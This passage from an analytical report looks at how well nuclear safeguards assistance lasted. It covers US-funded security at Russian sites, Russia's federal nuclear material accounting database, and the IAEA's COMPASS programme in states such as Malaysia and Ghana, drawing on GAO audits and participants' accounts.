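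US law then made the assistance difficult to resume. Starting in fiscal 2015, Congress barred NNSA from funding most new work in Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver, and no secretary had granted one by the time GAO reported in 2020.

The programme had finished many of its projects by the end of 2014, but NNSA did not have complete records, so GAO could not work out what share was finished. Members of one project team thought their site was 90% complete. At another site, several kilometres of modern fencing with guard towers and sensors were still incomplete. A third lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material they protected and a $300,000 update of its alarm and security software. NNSA had committed the money for both, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing the agreements.

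The national projects were further along. NNSA reported that at least ten of its eleven projects to support Russian regulation, inspection, training and related work were complete or mostly complete, including one on a national inventory database.

The end of US funding was a poor test of what Russia could sustain, because it came three years early and during a political crisis, and almost nobody from the United States could go back to see the result. In 2019 NNSA told Congress that it could not directly monitor the sites without new contracts or some modest cooperation. The Russian government also refused GAO's request to interview officials and site staff. The most recent direct assessments of the sites that GAO could find were mostly from 2014 or earlier.

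### Failed or unknown

The relationship ended badly, but the evidence does not show that the whole programme failed. The site that Americans revisited in 2002 had failed, since its equipment no longer worked. The condition of most of the 25 sites after 2014 is unknown because nobody has published whether their equipment still worked.

The missing fence is also in this second category. The site planned to finish it and may have done so. Some cameras and monitoring equipment from the programme's early years were outdated by 2014 and needed replacing, but this does not show whether Russia replaced them.

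The evidence for the years after 2014 is expert opinion, which is much weaker than evidence from a site visit. GAO interviewed six experts from outside government, who thought that Russian sites had probably maintained their defences against outsiders but probably lacked adequate protection against their own staff. Site managers preferred to spend money on guards and fences, and when cooperation ended the Russian government did not require enough protection against insiders.

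A guard at the gate may not notice an employee who is allowed to handle plutonium and takes a few grams at a time, but regular measurements may eventually reveal the loss. One of the experts thought that Russia's security services had made insider theft less likely in the short term by tightening their control of the closed cities, but worried that sites might then neglect their accounting systems. A lack of reported thefts would not show that none had happened, because a site with poor accounts might not know that anything was missing.

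### Which kinds of help held up

The five main kinds of help have different track records, and for most of them there is much more evidence from before December 2014 than from after.

| Kind of help | Before support ended | After support ended |
|---|---|---|
| Training | By 2006, 980 people had attended courses for inspectors, according to GAO | No published figures on who stayed or whom they taught |
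| Equipment | Reduced risk at many sites, but broke down at one between 1998 and 2002; early items were outdated by 2014 | Condition mostly unknown |
| Procedures | Site organisation improved, but staff sometimes ignored basic rules, and testing remained a concern | Daily practice unknown |
| Regulation | 67 regulations enacted by 2006, 35% of those planned | Further improvements, but compliance mostly unknown |
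| Funding | Many sites could not afford parts or technical support in 2001, as GAO found | Some Russian money, but observers disagreed on whether it was enough |

The best evidence of lasting change is in regulation. NNSA's work with Rosatom on regulations stopped in 2014, but NNSA kept working with Rostekhnadzor, the regulator for Russia's civilian nuclear facilities, and gave technical support on eleven regulations. People GAO interviewed said the rules had improved, including since 2014. Regulations also don't need spare parts to stay in force, as equipment does to keep working. But the Americans were still helping to write these rules, so the improvement does not show what Russia would have done alone. It was mostly unknown whether sites complied, and the fines for breaking the rules were thought to be negligible.

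The evidence of decline is clearest for equipment. Some of the problems began with the department's choice of equipment. Under Russian rules, nuclear sites may use only certified equipment, and the government might not pay to maintain anything else. In 2007 GAO found uncertified American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material at eight sites. The department had long argued that certification was Russia's responsibility, but it ended up paying for some of it. If the department had obtained certification before delivery, the sites would have had a better claim to Russian maintenance money. By 2001 the teams were already choosing more Russian-made equipment, because sites could service it and find parts more easily.

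Some of the benefit of training probably outlasted US support, since trained staff would remember part of what they had learned. The department had also paid for institutions that could keep teaching, including a graduate programme in Moscow and a $24 million training and maintenance centre near Murmansk for the Russian military. These were more likely to last than a series of visiting lecturers, but GAO's account includes no published figures on their work after 2014.

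Procedures cost almost nothing to keep, but staff can easily ignore them, as the open gate in 2001 shows. A site needs a manager who checks that staff follow them and has some reason to care about the result. If regulators rarely punish a breach, the manager has less reason to check.

Funding affects nearly everything else. In 2006 a senior Rosatom official said that Russia no longer needed American help, but officials at three of the four institutes GAO visited that year were worried about paying for maintenance. Both may have been right, because the Russian state had become much richer while some institutes received no regular government money for their MPC&A systems. After 2014 the people GAO interviewed still disagreed about whether funding was sufficient, but generally agreed that it varied by site. One expert said that sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes,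 could pay for security more easily. Others feared that managers would cut security early in a recession because it earned nothing.

The most durable results may have come from moving nuclear material into fewer places, because an emptied storeroom no longer needs cameras or inventories. The institute at Obninsk reduced the number of buildings with weapons-usable material from 22 to seven, and Luch, an institute near Moscow, went from 28 to four. At the Krylov institute in St Petersburg, the department finished installing security systems in 1998 and later helped remove all the highly enriched uranium.

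But American money could also discourage sites from giving up their nuclear material. In 2000, officials at Luch, which was converting highly enriched uranium into a form unsuitable for weapons, told GAO that other sites were reluctant to give up their material because they believed they would receive more money and support by keeping it.

### Ukraine and the missing transition plans

The United States had also helped Ukraine with MPC&A since the 1990s, and it greatly expanded its nuclear security and safety work there after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Congress gave NNSA an extra $161.3 million to respond to the invasion. The work has included radiation detectors, emergency power systems, security upgrades and training, much of which is unrelated to accounting. According to GAO's *Ukraine* (2025), the war has made it harder to check that equipment arrived and works.

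NNSA intends to hand over some of the security work to Ukrainian organisations. But GAO found that NNSA had not documented plans for doing so, and recommended that it formalise them. NNSA officials said the uncertainty of the war made such planning difficult, but the Department of Energy agreed with the recommendation.

The officials have a point, because nobody can reliably budget for spare parts at a site that may be attacked or lose its staff. But the department also had no specific maintenance plan for the Russian site that fell into disrepair, and the department could not return there for years. A plan for Ukraine could be short and be revised as the war changes. It could name the organisation that will maintain each system, estimate the yearly cost, and set out which tasks Ukrainian staff should take over first if American support stops without warning.

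## The Russian national database of nuclear material

While American teams were equipping individual sites in Russia, the United States helped build the Federal Information System for Nuclear Material Control and Accounting (FIS), a central database that would show the Russian government how much nuclear material each site held. Every civilian organisation that held the material was meant to report to it.

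Nearly everything published about the FIS comes from people who worked on it. *The Russian Federal Information System for Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* (Berchik, Babcock and colleagues, 2002), for example, was written by people from the Russian atomic energy ministry, its crisis centre, the US Department of Energy and two American national laboratories. The most critical account is *Developing a nuclear material control and accounting system in Russia* (2013) by Kovchegin, who had worked for a contractor to the department. GAO's auditors covered the database only briefly in their 2001 report. The participants had good reasons to present the project as a success, so their accounts of its problems are more convincing than their praise.

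### What the Soviet accounts left out

Soviet plants accounted for nuclear material largely by its monetary value. Kovchegin explains that they tracked this value from one stage of production to the next, and at each stage one employee was personally responsible for the material. Staff checked mass and isotopic composition mainly to ensure the final product met its specifications. Each operation had a standard allowance for losses. If the difference between what went in and what came out was within the combined allowances, nobody investigated it or measured the actual loss.

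If a plant puts 100 kg of uranium through three operations with a total loss allowance of 0.9 kg, and the actual loss is 0.4 kg, an employee could steal the other 0.5 kg without prompting any questions. Close surveillance of nuclear workers partly made up for this weakness until the Soviet Union collapsed.

In September 1994 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the government to develop a national accounting system for nuclear material, including a federal database. The United States wanted the system to record quantities instead of monetary value. The US database of nuclear material served as a model, and Russian specialists trained in how it worked.

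### The regulator and the ministry

The US Department of Energy first agreed to build the database with Russia's nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, whose work later passed to Rostekhnadzor. The database was one of six joint projects under an October 1995 agreement. The agreement was still with the regulator in 1997, but by then Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was developing part of the system with Atominform, an institute of the Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom, which became Rosatom in 2004).

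In July 1998 a decree by the Government of the Russian Federation, *Об утверждении Правил организации системы государственного учета и контроля ядерных материалов*, put Minatom in charge of creating the Federal Information System (FIS), keeping the national register and approving the reporting forms. The regulator could still inspect sites and check that the material was there. Babcock (2006), in *U.S. and Russian Cooperation on the Russian Federal Information System (FIS)*, dates the ministry's authority over the database to 2000. He may be referring to new rules that December, which required every organisation to report.

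The regulator lost the leading role in a project that had begun as its own, though none of these accounts describes an open dispute between the two bodies. A practical argument for the change was that the ministry knew the plants and could order most of them to report. The ministry also needed to know where all nuclear material was, because under the 1998 decree it was federal property.

The drawback was that the ministry would be collecting evidence of losses at its own plants. A regulator with its own database could look for suspicious figures and choose which sites to inspect without relying on the organisation it was supposed to oversee. The decree required the ministry to give regulators the information they needed, but the ministry still decided what information the forms required and how the system stored it.

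At least four agencies besides Rosatom handled weapons-usable material, mostly as finished items such as fuel assemblies, which staff can count. Rosatom's plants also had powders and solutions, which staff have to measure. According to Kovchegin, Rosatom led the development of the accounting rules and did not always consider the other agencies' circumstances.

The FIS also did not cover all of Russia's nuclear material, although GAO described it in 2001 as a way for Russia to track its total inventory. The decree left material in nuclear weapons and military reactors to separate rules, so even if every entry had been correct, the database would not have shown how much nuclear material Russia had.

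Atominform developed the software, while the ministry's Situation and Crisis Center managed the system and dealt with the organisations that reported to it. The system moved from the institute to the crisis centre in 2005.

### What an organisation reports

The FIS relies on two kinds of report. An inventory listing shows the stock on a particular date, and an inventory change report shows what has since arrived, left or otherwise changed. Each record gives the reporting organisation or area, the owner, a programme code, the batch, the kind of material and, where relevant, its enrichment. A batch can combine many entries from a site's own records, so the FIS does not have to list every container.

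The developers originally wanted every material balance area, a part of a site with its own account, to report by the "full-function" method. An area would send listings on a schedule set by the category of its material, and a separate report for each change. At the end of the period, the site and the FIS would reconcile their figures and close the books.

Suppose an area lists 500 kg at the start of a period, then reports receipts of 40 kg and shipments of 28 kg. The FIS should now show 512 kg. If the next listing gives 504 kg, staff have to explain the 8 kg difference. Somebody may have forgotten to report a shipment, or entered a batch under the wrong kind of material. Once they have corrected the records, the new listing becomes the opening balance for the next period.

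Reports of individual shipments also let the database compare the sender's figure with the receiver's. In the American database, the two sides' data had to be compatible, but they could still report different weights. The U.S. FIS project team corrected a study of that database by Russian specialists, which had stated that senders and receivers had reconciled all their discrepancies. Two scales rarely agree exactly, so forcing the figures to match would hide measurement errors that an inspector might want to see.

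### From 14 enterprises to the whole civilian sector

Between 1996 and 1999 the project produced a design and a prototype, and several facilities began trial reporting. In 2000 it started work on full-function reporting with 14 enterprises, according to *Minatom of Russia Situation and Crisis Center* (2001), a conference abstract about the operator.

GAO found that by February 2001, 20% of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to the database. The Department of Energy had identified 40 such sites, so about eight were reporting. That is fewer than 14, probably because some of the 14 enterprises were still preparing to report or had no weapons-usable material. Department officials expected that it would take at least three more years for all the sites to report even some data.

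Most enterprises still could not use the full method in 2002. They had no automated accounting systems and no money to develop them, and without such a system staff would have to prepare a separate report by hand for every change. About a quarter of the Category 1 material balance areas, those with the most sensitive material, were using the full method, but Berchik and colleagues acknowledge that every area using it did so under an American contract. This showed that the method could work when the United States paid for it, but not that the enterprises would continue at their own expense.

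American money did not always make reporting easier. The US programme also helped enterprises install local accounting systems, which the developers had treated as separate from the FIS. Some were incompatible with it and needed major changes. *Ensuring the Sustainability of Russian Federation National Nuclear Material Accounting System* (Pitel, Kasumova et al., 2006) reports that nobody who had put money or work into these systems wanted to redesign them.

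Russia therefore adopted a simpler method in December 2000. Each organisation would send one summary of its stock a year, which did not require an automated system. That winter, more than 100 enterprise staff attended five training sessions on preparing and sending reports. All organisations in the civilian sector submitted their first summary listing in January 2002, and quarterly summaries of changes followed in 2003. Organisations had to submit every report on paper with the director's signature, but could add an electronic copy.

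The ministry now had some information from every civilian organisation, including those that might have taken years to buy a computer system. This happened much faster than the department had expected, although its forecast also covered sites outside the civilian sector. Enterprises had to learn the common codes and appoint somebody to prepare the report, and a more detailed method would also require both steps.

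But the summaries left out details that could reveal a loss. If one storeroom is 5 kg short and another has 5 kg too much, the organisation's total does not change. Quarterly totals also make it hard to trace a missing delivery, because a plant may have shipped material to several customers who each had other suppliers. The organisations' yearly figures were, in Babcock's words, "not required to balance" in 2006, so an unexplained 8 kg could remain in the books.

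The ministry soon wanted more detail, including individual shipments and receipts. After a 2003 workshop with the managers of the American database, the developers proposed a compromise called universal reporting. *Proposals for the Future Development of the Russian Automated Federal Information System* (Martyanov, Pitel and colleagues, 2004) describes the main element of universal reporting, the reporting area. It could be one material balance area, several, or a whole organisation, depending on what the organisation and the ministry agreed.

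| | Full-function | Summarised | Universal, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Each material balance area | The whole organisation | An agreed reporting area |
| Inventory listings | On a schedule set by category of material | Once a year | Frequency depends on the case |
| Changes in stock | A report for each change | Quarterly totals from 2003 | A report for each transaction |

A joint US-Russian committee approved the plan in August 2003, and the new method was due to start in January 2008. Snytnikov and Osokina, members of the operator's staff, date the change to reporting areas to 2007–2009 in *Information Interaction with IAEA on Nuclear Import and Export*. Moving from an approved plan to general use took at least four years, even with a working database and American support.

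In mid-2003, the FIS was collecting yearly totals on summary forms, but the forms for individual movements and for anomalies were still in development, according to *Federal Automated Information System of Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* (2003). The forms for imports, exports and foreign-owned material existed only as a concept.

### The 2006 sustainability plan

By 2006 the two governments expected American technical assistance to shrink from 2008 and end by 2013. Rosatom was preparing a long-term plan for the FIS, whose main parts were operating the system, revising the regulations, checking the data, improving communications and holding regular training. It intended to prioritize these tasks based partly on a survey about how to improve reporting.

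Running the database partly meant replacing equipment before it failed. With American support, the project had bought new hardware every four or five years, and the plan provided for new versions of the software every three to five. In 2002 the developers decided to replace their database software. They finished the change on the development computers in early 2004, but in 2006 the version in daily use still ran on the old software, which Pitel and colleagues by then considered very outdated. The delay shows that maintenance can fall behind even while a donor is still helping.

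The changes to the regulations were mainly for universal reporting. Pitel and colleagues hoped that this reporting would give Rosatom enough detail to make the system worth paying for, without burdening the enterprises so much that their reports became late or inaccurate. This was probably the most important idea in the plan, because Rosatom would have to keep paying after the Americans stopped.

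The project worked with Rostekhnadzor to develop a procedure, called ProFIS, for checking the data. Reviewers compared the accounting documents at an organisation with the data in the FIS. They had completed the first reviews by 2006, and the participants called the procedure a good model for monitoring the system.

Communications needed the most improvement. Nearly all reports still arrived on paper, mostly by courier, and someone had to type them into the database. The plan included standard software for enterprises to prepare electronic reports. Without it, more detailed reporting would have required far more typing and created more chances for mistakes.

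The training was for developers, operators, the people who prepared reports and those who monitored the system. The project had also contracted the original developers to pass on what they knew. A newsletter, *FIS News*, published articles by the reporting organisations about their experience. All this could help the system survive when key people left, but only if somebody kept organising the courses and people had a reason to attend them.

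The FIS planners began about seven years before support was due to end, a much better start than at the Russian site whose equipment fell into disrepair after 1998. However, Pitel and colleagues give neither the plan's costs nor a budget to cover them after 2013.

### Who runs it and who pays

The Government of the Russian Federation's *Об утверждении Положения о системе государственного учета и контроля ядерных материалов* (2008) made the legal responsibilities clearer. The decree requires Rosatom to operate and develop the FIS, and each organisation to equip its own accounting system and train its staff. Rosatom therefore most likely pays for the central database, and each organisation for its own system and training, but the decree contains no budget figures and the operator's papers give no costs for either part.

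The committee had set a deadline of the end of 2012 for the FIS to be able to continue without American help. A year later, Kovchegin thought it was still unclear how far Russia could support it. The central system was in place, and most sites were now reporting electronically, a great improvement on 2006, when couriers carried the reports. But small, poorly funded sites could not afford the information systems they needed, and some still used paper.

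The FIS appears to have outlasted American support. In a paper for the IAEA's 2014 safeguards symposium, Snytnikov and Osokina wrote that the crisis centre had also taken charge of Russia's reports to the IAEA on imports and exports. These reports had been produced for 25 years on separate software, which had changed little. Since 2010 the centre had been linking that software to the FIS. Under a 2011 agreement it also received customs data, which it compared with the organisations' reports.

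The latest evidence is an undated abstract by Osokina and Erygin, *Information support in fulfilling the Russian Federation's international obligations*, probably for the 2018 symposium. They worked for CC Atomsafety, a state enterprise that may be the crisis centre under a new name. They describe a national centre that still collects and processes accounting data, and whose work includes a federal database. If the abstract is from 2018, the register was still working more than three years after nearly all American support had ended.

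Russia had its own reasons to keep the database. Its agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States require it to account separately for certain nuclear material, and the centre prepares yearly reports for these partners. Rosatom could hardly meet these obligations without a central record, which made the database harder to abandon than if it had only satisfied an American contract.

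This is better evidence of a lasting result than exists for most of the equipment at the sites. But it comes from the people who run the database, and they do not report how many organisations submit late or how often the figures are wrong.

### Checking the entries against the stock

The register can be wrong even if every report arrives on time. The ProFIS reviewers would notice if a clerk had typed 15 kg instead of 51 kg, because the site's document would have the correct number, but they would miss an error in the document itself. In the earlier example, if 8 kg of the original 500 kg had never existed, the organisation could report 500 kg, add the receipts, subtract the shipments and arrive at exactly 512 kg. Its books would balance every year until somebody measured the material.

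Customs data are a stronger check because they come from outside the organisation. They might reveal an export that a plant had failed to report, but they cannot reveal a theft from a storeroom. To detect a theft, staff or inspectors have to count the containers, check the seals and measure at least some of the contents.

The 1998 decree required an initial physical inventory at nuclear facilities and stores. According to Kovchegin, only a handful of sites had carried out one that would meet international standards by 2013, and these included parts of research facilities with fairly small amounts of material. The major production sites, which held dozens of tonnes, had not done so. The authorities had decided that the records inherited from the Soviet system were good enough for those sites, so the new register began with figures from the accounting system it was meant to replace.

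The decision is understandable, because measuring dozens of tonnes would have taken a lot of time and staff. A joint working group reported in December 2011 that the sites still needed 143 pieces of equipment. If the ministry had insisted on measuring everything first, the FIS might have had no national coverage in 2002. But the ministry could have accepted the old figures provisionally and set dates for replacing them with measurements, beginning with the material most useful in a bomb.

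The 2008 decree requires organisations to carry out physical inventories, calculate the difference from their records and estimate the error in that difference. They must report anomalies to Rosatom and the regulator. However, the FIS receives only combined figures for each reporting area, while the detailed records stay at the site. Officials can see these records during an inspection or on request, but Kovchegin found that nobody routinely checked their quality.

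Regularly checking a sample would cost much less than measuring everything. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, and 20 of them do not match the register. An inspector who measures 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 150, the chance rises to about 96%. The inspector would need a reliable instrument and a list of individual containers, which is another reason to keep detailed records at the site. The United States had given Russian inspectors measuring instruments and training for this kind of work.

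Rostekhnadzor has continued to develop guidance on physical checks. In 2017 it produced *Recommendations for accounting of nuclear materials during their physical inventory*, which also covers how to analyse the results. In 2018 it approved *Рекомендации по организации и проведению административного контроля*, on how organisations should check their own accounting. Both are recommendations, so they do not show how many sites have replaced their Soviet figures with measured ones.

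## What recipient states say, and what their safeguards records show

People who worked on Russia's database wrote most of its published history. Much of what officials in other countries have said about safeguards assistance is similarly weak evidence, because it appears on the IAEA's own website and usually dates from when the help was still arriving. A research centre in Vienna interviewed officials from 17 states in 2022–2023 and heard more about what had gone wrong. The IAEA's safeguards records could be used to check these accounts, but the most useful records are confidential.

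### How COMPASS works

COMPASS combines the IAEA's courses, software and advisory missions into a single multi-year plan for a few states at a time. It is closer to mentoring than anything else the agency does for national authorities. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* describes how it works.

The process starts with a mission from ISSAS, an advisory service that the IAEA has run since 2004. After a preparatory visit, a team reads the state's laws and procedures, interviews officials and watches them at work, according to Mutluer's *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*. In Cameroon in July 2024, for example, the team visited a site in Douala that is under safeguards but is not a nuclear facility. Since 2021 the guidelines have also included criteria that a state can use to assess itself before a mission, as Bangladesh first did in 2022.

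The IAEA and the state's officials set priorities in six areas:

- laws and regulations;
- accounting for nuclear material, controlling it and reporting on it;
- export and import controls;
- the national system's information technology;
- national inspections, and help for the IAEA's own inspectors;
- resources, recruitment and training.

They turn these into a workplan with a timetable and performance indicators, which the state must approve. The IAEA then looks for up to three partner countries with suitable experience to help carry it out. A partner might host a study visit or help draft a procedure. Every quarter, the COMPASS team checks progress against the workplan and sends a summary to a director in the safeguards department.

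The IAEA does not give the indicators in its progress brief, so outsiders cannot tell whether they measure outputs or outcomes. Suppose a mission finds that an authority has no written procedure for inspecting the users of nuclear material. Under the workplan, the problem could count as solved when the authority approves a procedure, which would be an output, or only once inspectors had followed the procedure at every site for a year, which would be an outcome.

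### The pilot and the first regular cycle

The pilot ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA counts 96 activities, or about 14 per state. Each state had roughly one every two months, which is more contact with the same helpers than most courses give an authority.

Some of this help came from people who do the same job in other states. *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022) describes experts from partner states helping to draft procedures and national training programmes. The Czech regulator gave four webinars, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one of the pilot states, according to the IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting*. Türkiye was preparing for its first nuclear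 power plant and needed training for the plant's staff and the regulator. A Turkish official praised the IAEA's experts as flexible and devoted, but he was speaking at an IAEA event while the pilot was still under way.

The IAEA reports that the pilot led to new laws, regulations "and/or" procedures across the seven states, but it gives no breakdown by country. A state that passed a nuclear act and one that wrote a short internal procedure would both fit this description.

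In 2024, the first year of the next cycle, the IAEA delivered 16 activities for Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Eight were kick-off events and bilateral meetings. Of the other eight, five were for Bangladesh, including a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant, and three were for Ghana. Bolivia did not have its advisory mission until March 2025, which left less than two years of the three-year cycle for the work meant to follow it.

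A slow first year is not a serious fault in a programme that tries to find out what a state needs before sending help. But the number of activities is a poor measure of progress, since half of the 16 were introductions.

The IAEA planned to end the cycle with a final report and later to evaluate whether the national systems had made lasting improvements. No final report, evaluation or second-year progress brief appears to be public yet, though the final report may not be ready. The seven pilot states could tell the agency more about lasting results, because their part in the programme ended in March 2023. By October 2026 the agency had had three and a half years to ask them which procedures they were still using.

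Saudi Arabia has moved from recipient to contributor. It is one of 18 partner states in the current cycle and one of nine that have given money. Giving money is a stronger endorsement of the programme than a quotation on a website. It doesn't show that the kingdom's own safeguards authority can now manage without help, because a rich state can fund a programme whether or not its own inspectors are competent.

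### Malaysia's new law

Malaysia is the pilot state with the most detailed public account. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official at its Department of Atomic Energy, called COMPASS "a game changer". She said it had helped her department identify gaps, review its safeguards regulations, develop technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training.

The licence conditions may have been the quickest of these to take effect, because a regulator can often change them without waiting for parliament and operators must comply to keep their licences. But neither she nor the IAEA names the conditions or guidelines, so outsiders cannot check whether they are still in use.

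Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing (Amendment) Act received royal assent on 20 November 2025 and partly came into force on 1 December, according to Bernama's *Act A1779 Gazetted, Atomic Energy Regulatory Scope Expanded* (2025). The new requirements include systems of accounting for and control of nuclear material, as well as IAEA inspections and reporting, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Malaysia tightens nuclear law*. HHQ's *Beyond Nuclear Power*, a law firm's comparison with the old act, also lists a 24-hour reporting rule and describes the earlier law as focused on safety. The bill, published by the Parliament of Malaysia as *Atomic Energy Licensing (Amendment)* (2025), removes the definition of "Board" and adds one for the director general of the Department of Atomic Energy.

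COMPASS cannot have started this reform, though it may well have improved the parts on safeguards. The Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* for 2016 described Malaysia as already "nearing completion" of a revision of the same act, which was to incorporate the additional protocol. COMPASS began four years later, and parliament did not pass the amendment until 2025. Malaysia is also considering nuclear power, which would have given ministers their own reason to complete the reform.

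In November 2025, more than two and a half years after the pilot, Bernama reported that Malaysia still had not ratified its additional protocol. The new act may remove an obstacle to ratification, but it is too early to tell whether the department can enforce it. Some of its provisions may not yet apply, because the government is bringing the act into force in phases.

### Ghana's draft regulations

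The work in Ghana has mostly been on laws and procedures. The advisory mission took place in mid-2024, and later that year the IAEA held two rounds of online consultations on writing procedures and a briefing with its lawyers. In February 2025, officials from Ghana's Nuclear Regulatory Authority and attorney general's department spent four days in Vienna reviewing the country's nuclear law and safeguards regulations with IAEA staff, according to the Ghana Embassy's *COMPASS Joint Review of Nuclear Safeguards Related Regulations of Ghana*.

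It was sensible to invite the attorney general's department, because a regulator can agree on excellent wording with the IAEA and then wait years for another ministry to act on it. Ghana's ambassador called the workshop a significant milestone, but it was a review of legal texts, and the IAEA's progress brief is too early to show whether Ghana has adopted any changes or started using new procedures. The head of the regulator was also hopeful when the IAEA announced Ghana's selection, but he could then only say what he expected from the programme.

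Even if Ghana's accounts do improve, it will be hard to say who deserves the credit. From September 2019 until November 2025, the EU ran a €1.75 million project to strengthen the same regulator and its independence (Dankwah 2025, *Ghana, European Union strengthen Nuclear Safety Cooperation*). The two programmes overlapped for almost two years, so if the regulator hired a good inspector in 2025, both donors could reasonably count the hire as a result of their own programme.

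### Who pays for COMPASS

In 2024 the IAEA added COMPASS to its standard range of assistance, but it still funds COMPASS mainly through voluntary contributions. GAO explains why in a May 2024 report on the agency's safeguards programme.

In 2022 the IAEA's safeguards programme received $160.6 million from the agency's regular budget, to which all members must contribute, and $27.4 million in voluntary cash, or about 15% of the combined amount. The United States gave $17.6 million in cash for safeguards that year, nearly two-thirds of the voluntary cash if the American and IAEA figures are comparable. By comparison, NNSA allotted $14.1 million to INSEP in fiscal 2022.

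The regular budget has generally grown only with inflation since the 1980s, and sometimes by less. By October 2022, inflation had reduced the agency's purchasing power by 11% since July 2021. Its director general estimated that the 2023 budget needed a 9.9% price adjustment to keep up with inflation, but members agreed to 4.9%.

The IAEA does not allow voluntary money to pay for inspections or inspectors' salaries, because donors can stop giving it. That money can pay for training, information technology and temporary staff who are not inspectors. If donors withdrew, inspectors would still visit Cameroon, but programmes like COMPASS might stop sending people to help it prepare.

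Moving COMPASS into the regular budget would make its funding more secure, but that budget is growing so little that the money would probably have to come from other safeguards work. Voluntary funding also lets a few interested governments start something new without persuading all 178 members to pay for it. It is a reasonable way to fund a pilot but is much less suited to long-term help.

The full cost of helping one state is also unclear. Partners provide much of their help in kind, by hosting visits or lending experts, and American officials told GAO that the IAEA does not track the value of such contributions. A donor who wanted to compare the cost of COMPASS with that of an ordinary training course would have to guess what this help was worth.

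### What officials from 17 states said

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and VERTIC, a British organisation that works on treaty verification, asked officials what had made their governments act on safeguards and what had held them back. Mayhew summarises the findings in *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards*. The interviewees had been involved in their country's decision or in carrying it out. Many were regulators, and others were diplomats or ministry officials. The researchers sorted the answers into five themes and then held a workshop with officials and experts, which led to 24 recommendations.

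All 17 states had recently taken a formal step, such as bringing an agreement into force or amending a small quantities protocol. Their officials are therefore well placed to explain how a government completes such a step. But because the study covers only states that acted, it cannot show how these governments differ from others that received the same letters and workshops and did nothing. Mayhew mostly reports that "many" or "several" interviewees held a view, without giving numbers.

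Small offices are vulnerable to staff turnover, and in Sri Lanka one resignation stalled the legislation for the country's additional protocol for several years. Sri Lanka was already working on the legislation before the IAEA's board approved the protocol in 2018, but the legal expert responsible resigned in 2019 and emigrated. Nobody had replaced the expert by the time of the study, because money was short and the pandemic had made recruitment harder. Any successor would first need training in nuclear law.

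Officials in Saint Lucia often struggled to get permission to be away for even a few days for a course in Vienna. Some countries have few foreign embassies, so an official may have to fly to another country for a visa, wait there, fly home and only then travel to the course. Interviewees wanted more training in their own regions. They also suggested covering safeguards together with related subjects such as nuclear security and export controls, since the same few people often handle them all.

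Political priority was harder to get than technical advice. Most of the states said they had acted partly to get better access to nuclear technology for uses such as medicine. Benin brought its safeguards agreement into force, set up a regulator and passed a nuclear law because it wanted radiotherapy for cancer patients. This independent motive makes it more likely that the agreement would eventually have entered into force without NNSA's workshop.

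Guinea-Bissau created a commission to implement Resolution 1540 and also used it to deal with safeguards. A count of requests under the resolution would not include this benefit, because it came from officials who were already meeting.

Cameroon needed less help than almost any other recipient state. Its safeguards agreement dates from December 2004, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' disarmament commitments. The IAEA revised the standard small quantities protocol in 2005, but Cameroon kept the old text for another 14 years, until 2019. The government had no objection to the new text, but its radiation authority, founded in 2007, did not know how to make the change until the IAEA's director general wrote to explain the simple procedure and IAEA staff went through it at the agency's annual conference.

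A donor that gets no reply may conclude that a government isn't interested, when the only official who could reply is busy with other work. Many interviewees therefore valued regular reminders, even at the risk of "nagging". Reminders are cheap and, unlike courses, keep their value when the recipient leaves.

Officials also asked that help continue after an agreement enters into force. They wanted follow-up visits, and software that could record all of a country's nuclear and other radioactive material in one database instead of two or three. These requests are more convincing than general praise because they identify specific tasks that people still found difficult.

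### Agreements and protocols

Claims about legal steps are the easiest to check because the IAEA publishes which agreements each state has in force. At the end of 2024, only four non-nuclear-armed states had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol into force in 2026.

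States are also replacing the old small quantities protocol. GAO's figures imply that 22 states still had the original text at the end of 2022. The IAEA reported that 13 still had it at the end of June 2025, after six states had amended or rescinded theirs in the previous year. This decline supports what Cameroon's officials said, because it suggests that a patient campaign of letters and explanations works, although other pressures were also growing.

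These steps measure outreach fairly well but capacity poorly, because a state can amend its protocol with very little work. The difficult part comes afterwards, when the state has to find all its nuclear material and send the IAEA an initial report. The legal record is also a poor test of COMPASS. Cameroon amended its protocol more than four years before it joined the programme, and Malaysia finished the pilot and still had not ratified its additional protocol.

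### The IAEA's yearly conclusions

Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about the nuclear material in each state where it applies safeguards. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw it only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities.

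| | States with both agreements in force | Broader conclusion | Evaluation still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 134 | 74 | 60 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of states with both agreements rose by four, but the number with the broader conclusion rose by only one. If assistance had made many national systems much better, the second number might have risen more. The 2022 figures come from GAO and the 2025 figures from a European Union statement to the IAEA's board in June 2026.

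But these conclusions depend on much more than the quality of a state's accounts. Ukraine again did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. In Iran, the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities, and the EU blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. Iran had received safeguards training from Japan and support from the EU, but more of either would not have persuaded its government to let inspectors in.

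A state could also lose its safeguards conclusion even though its safeguards office worked exactly as before, because the IAEA decided to stop drawing conclusions for states with the original small quantities protocol.

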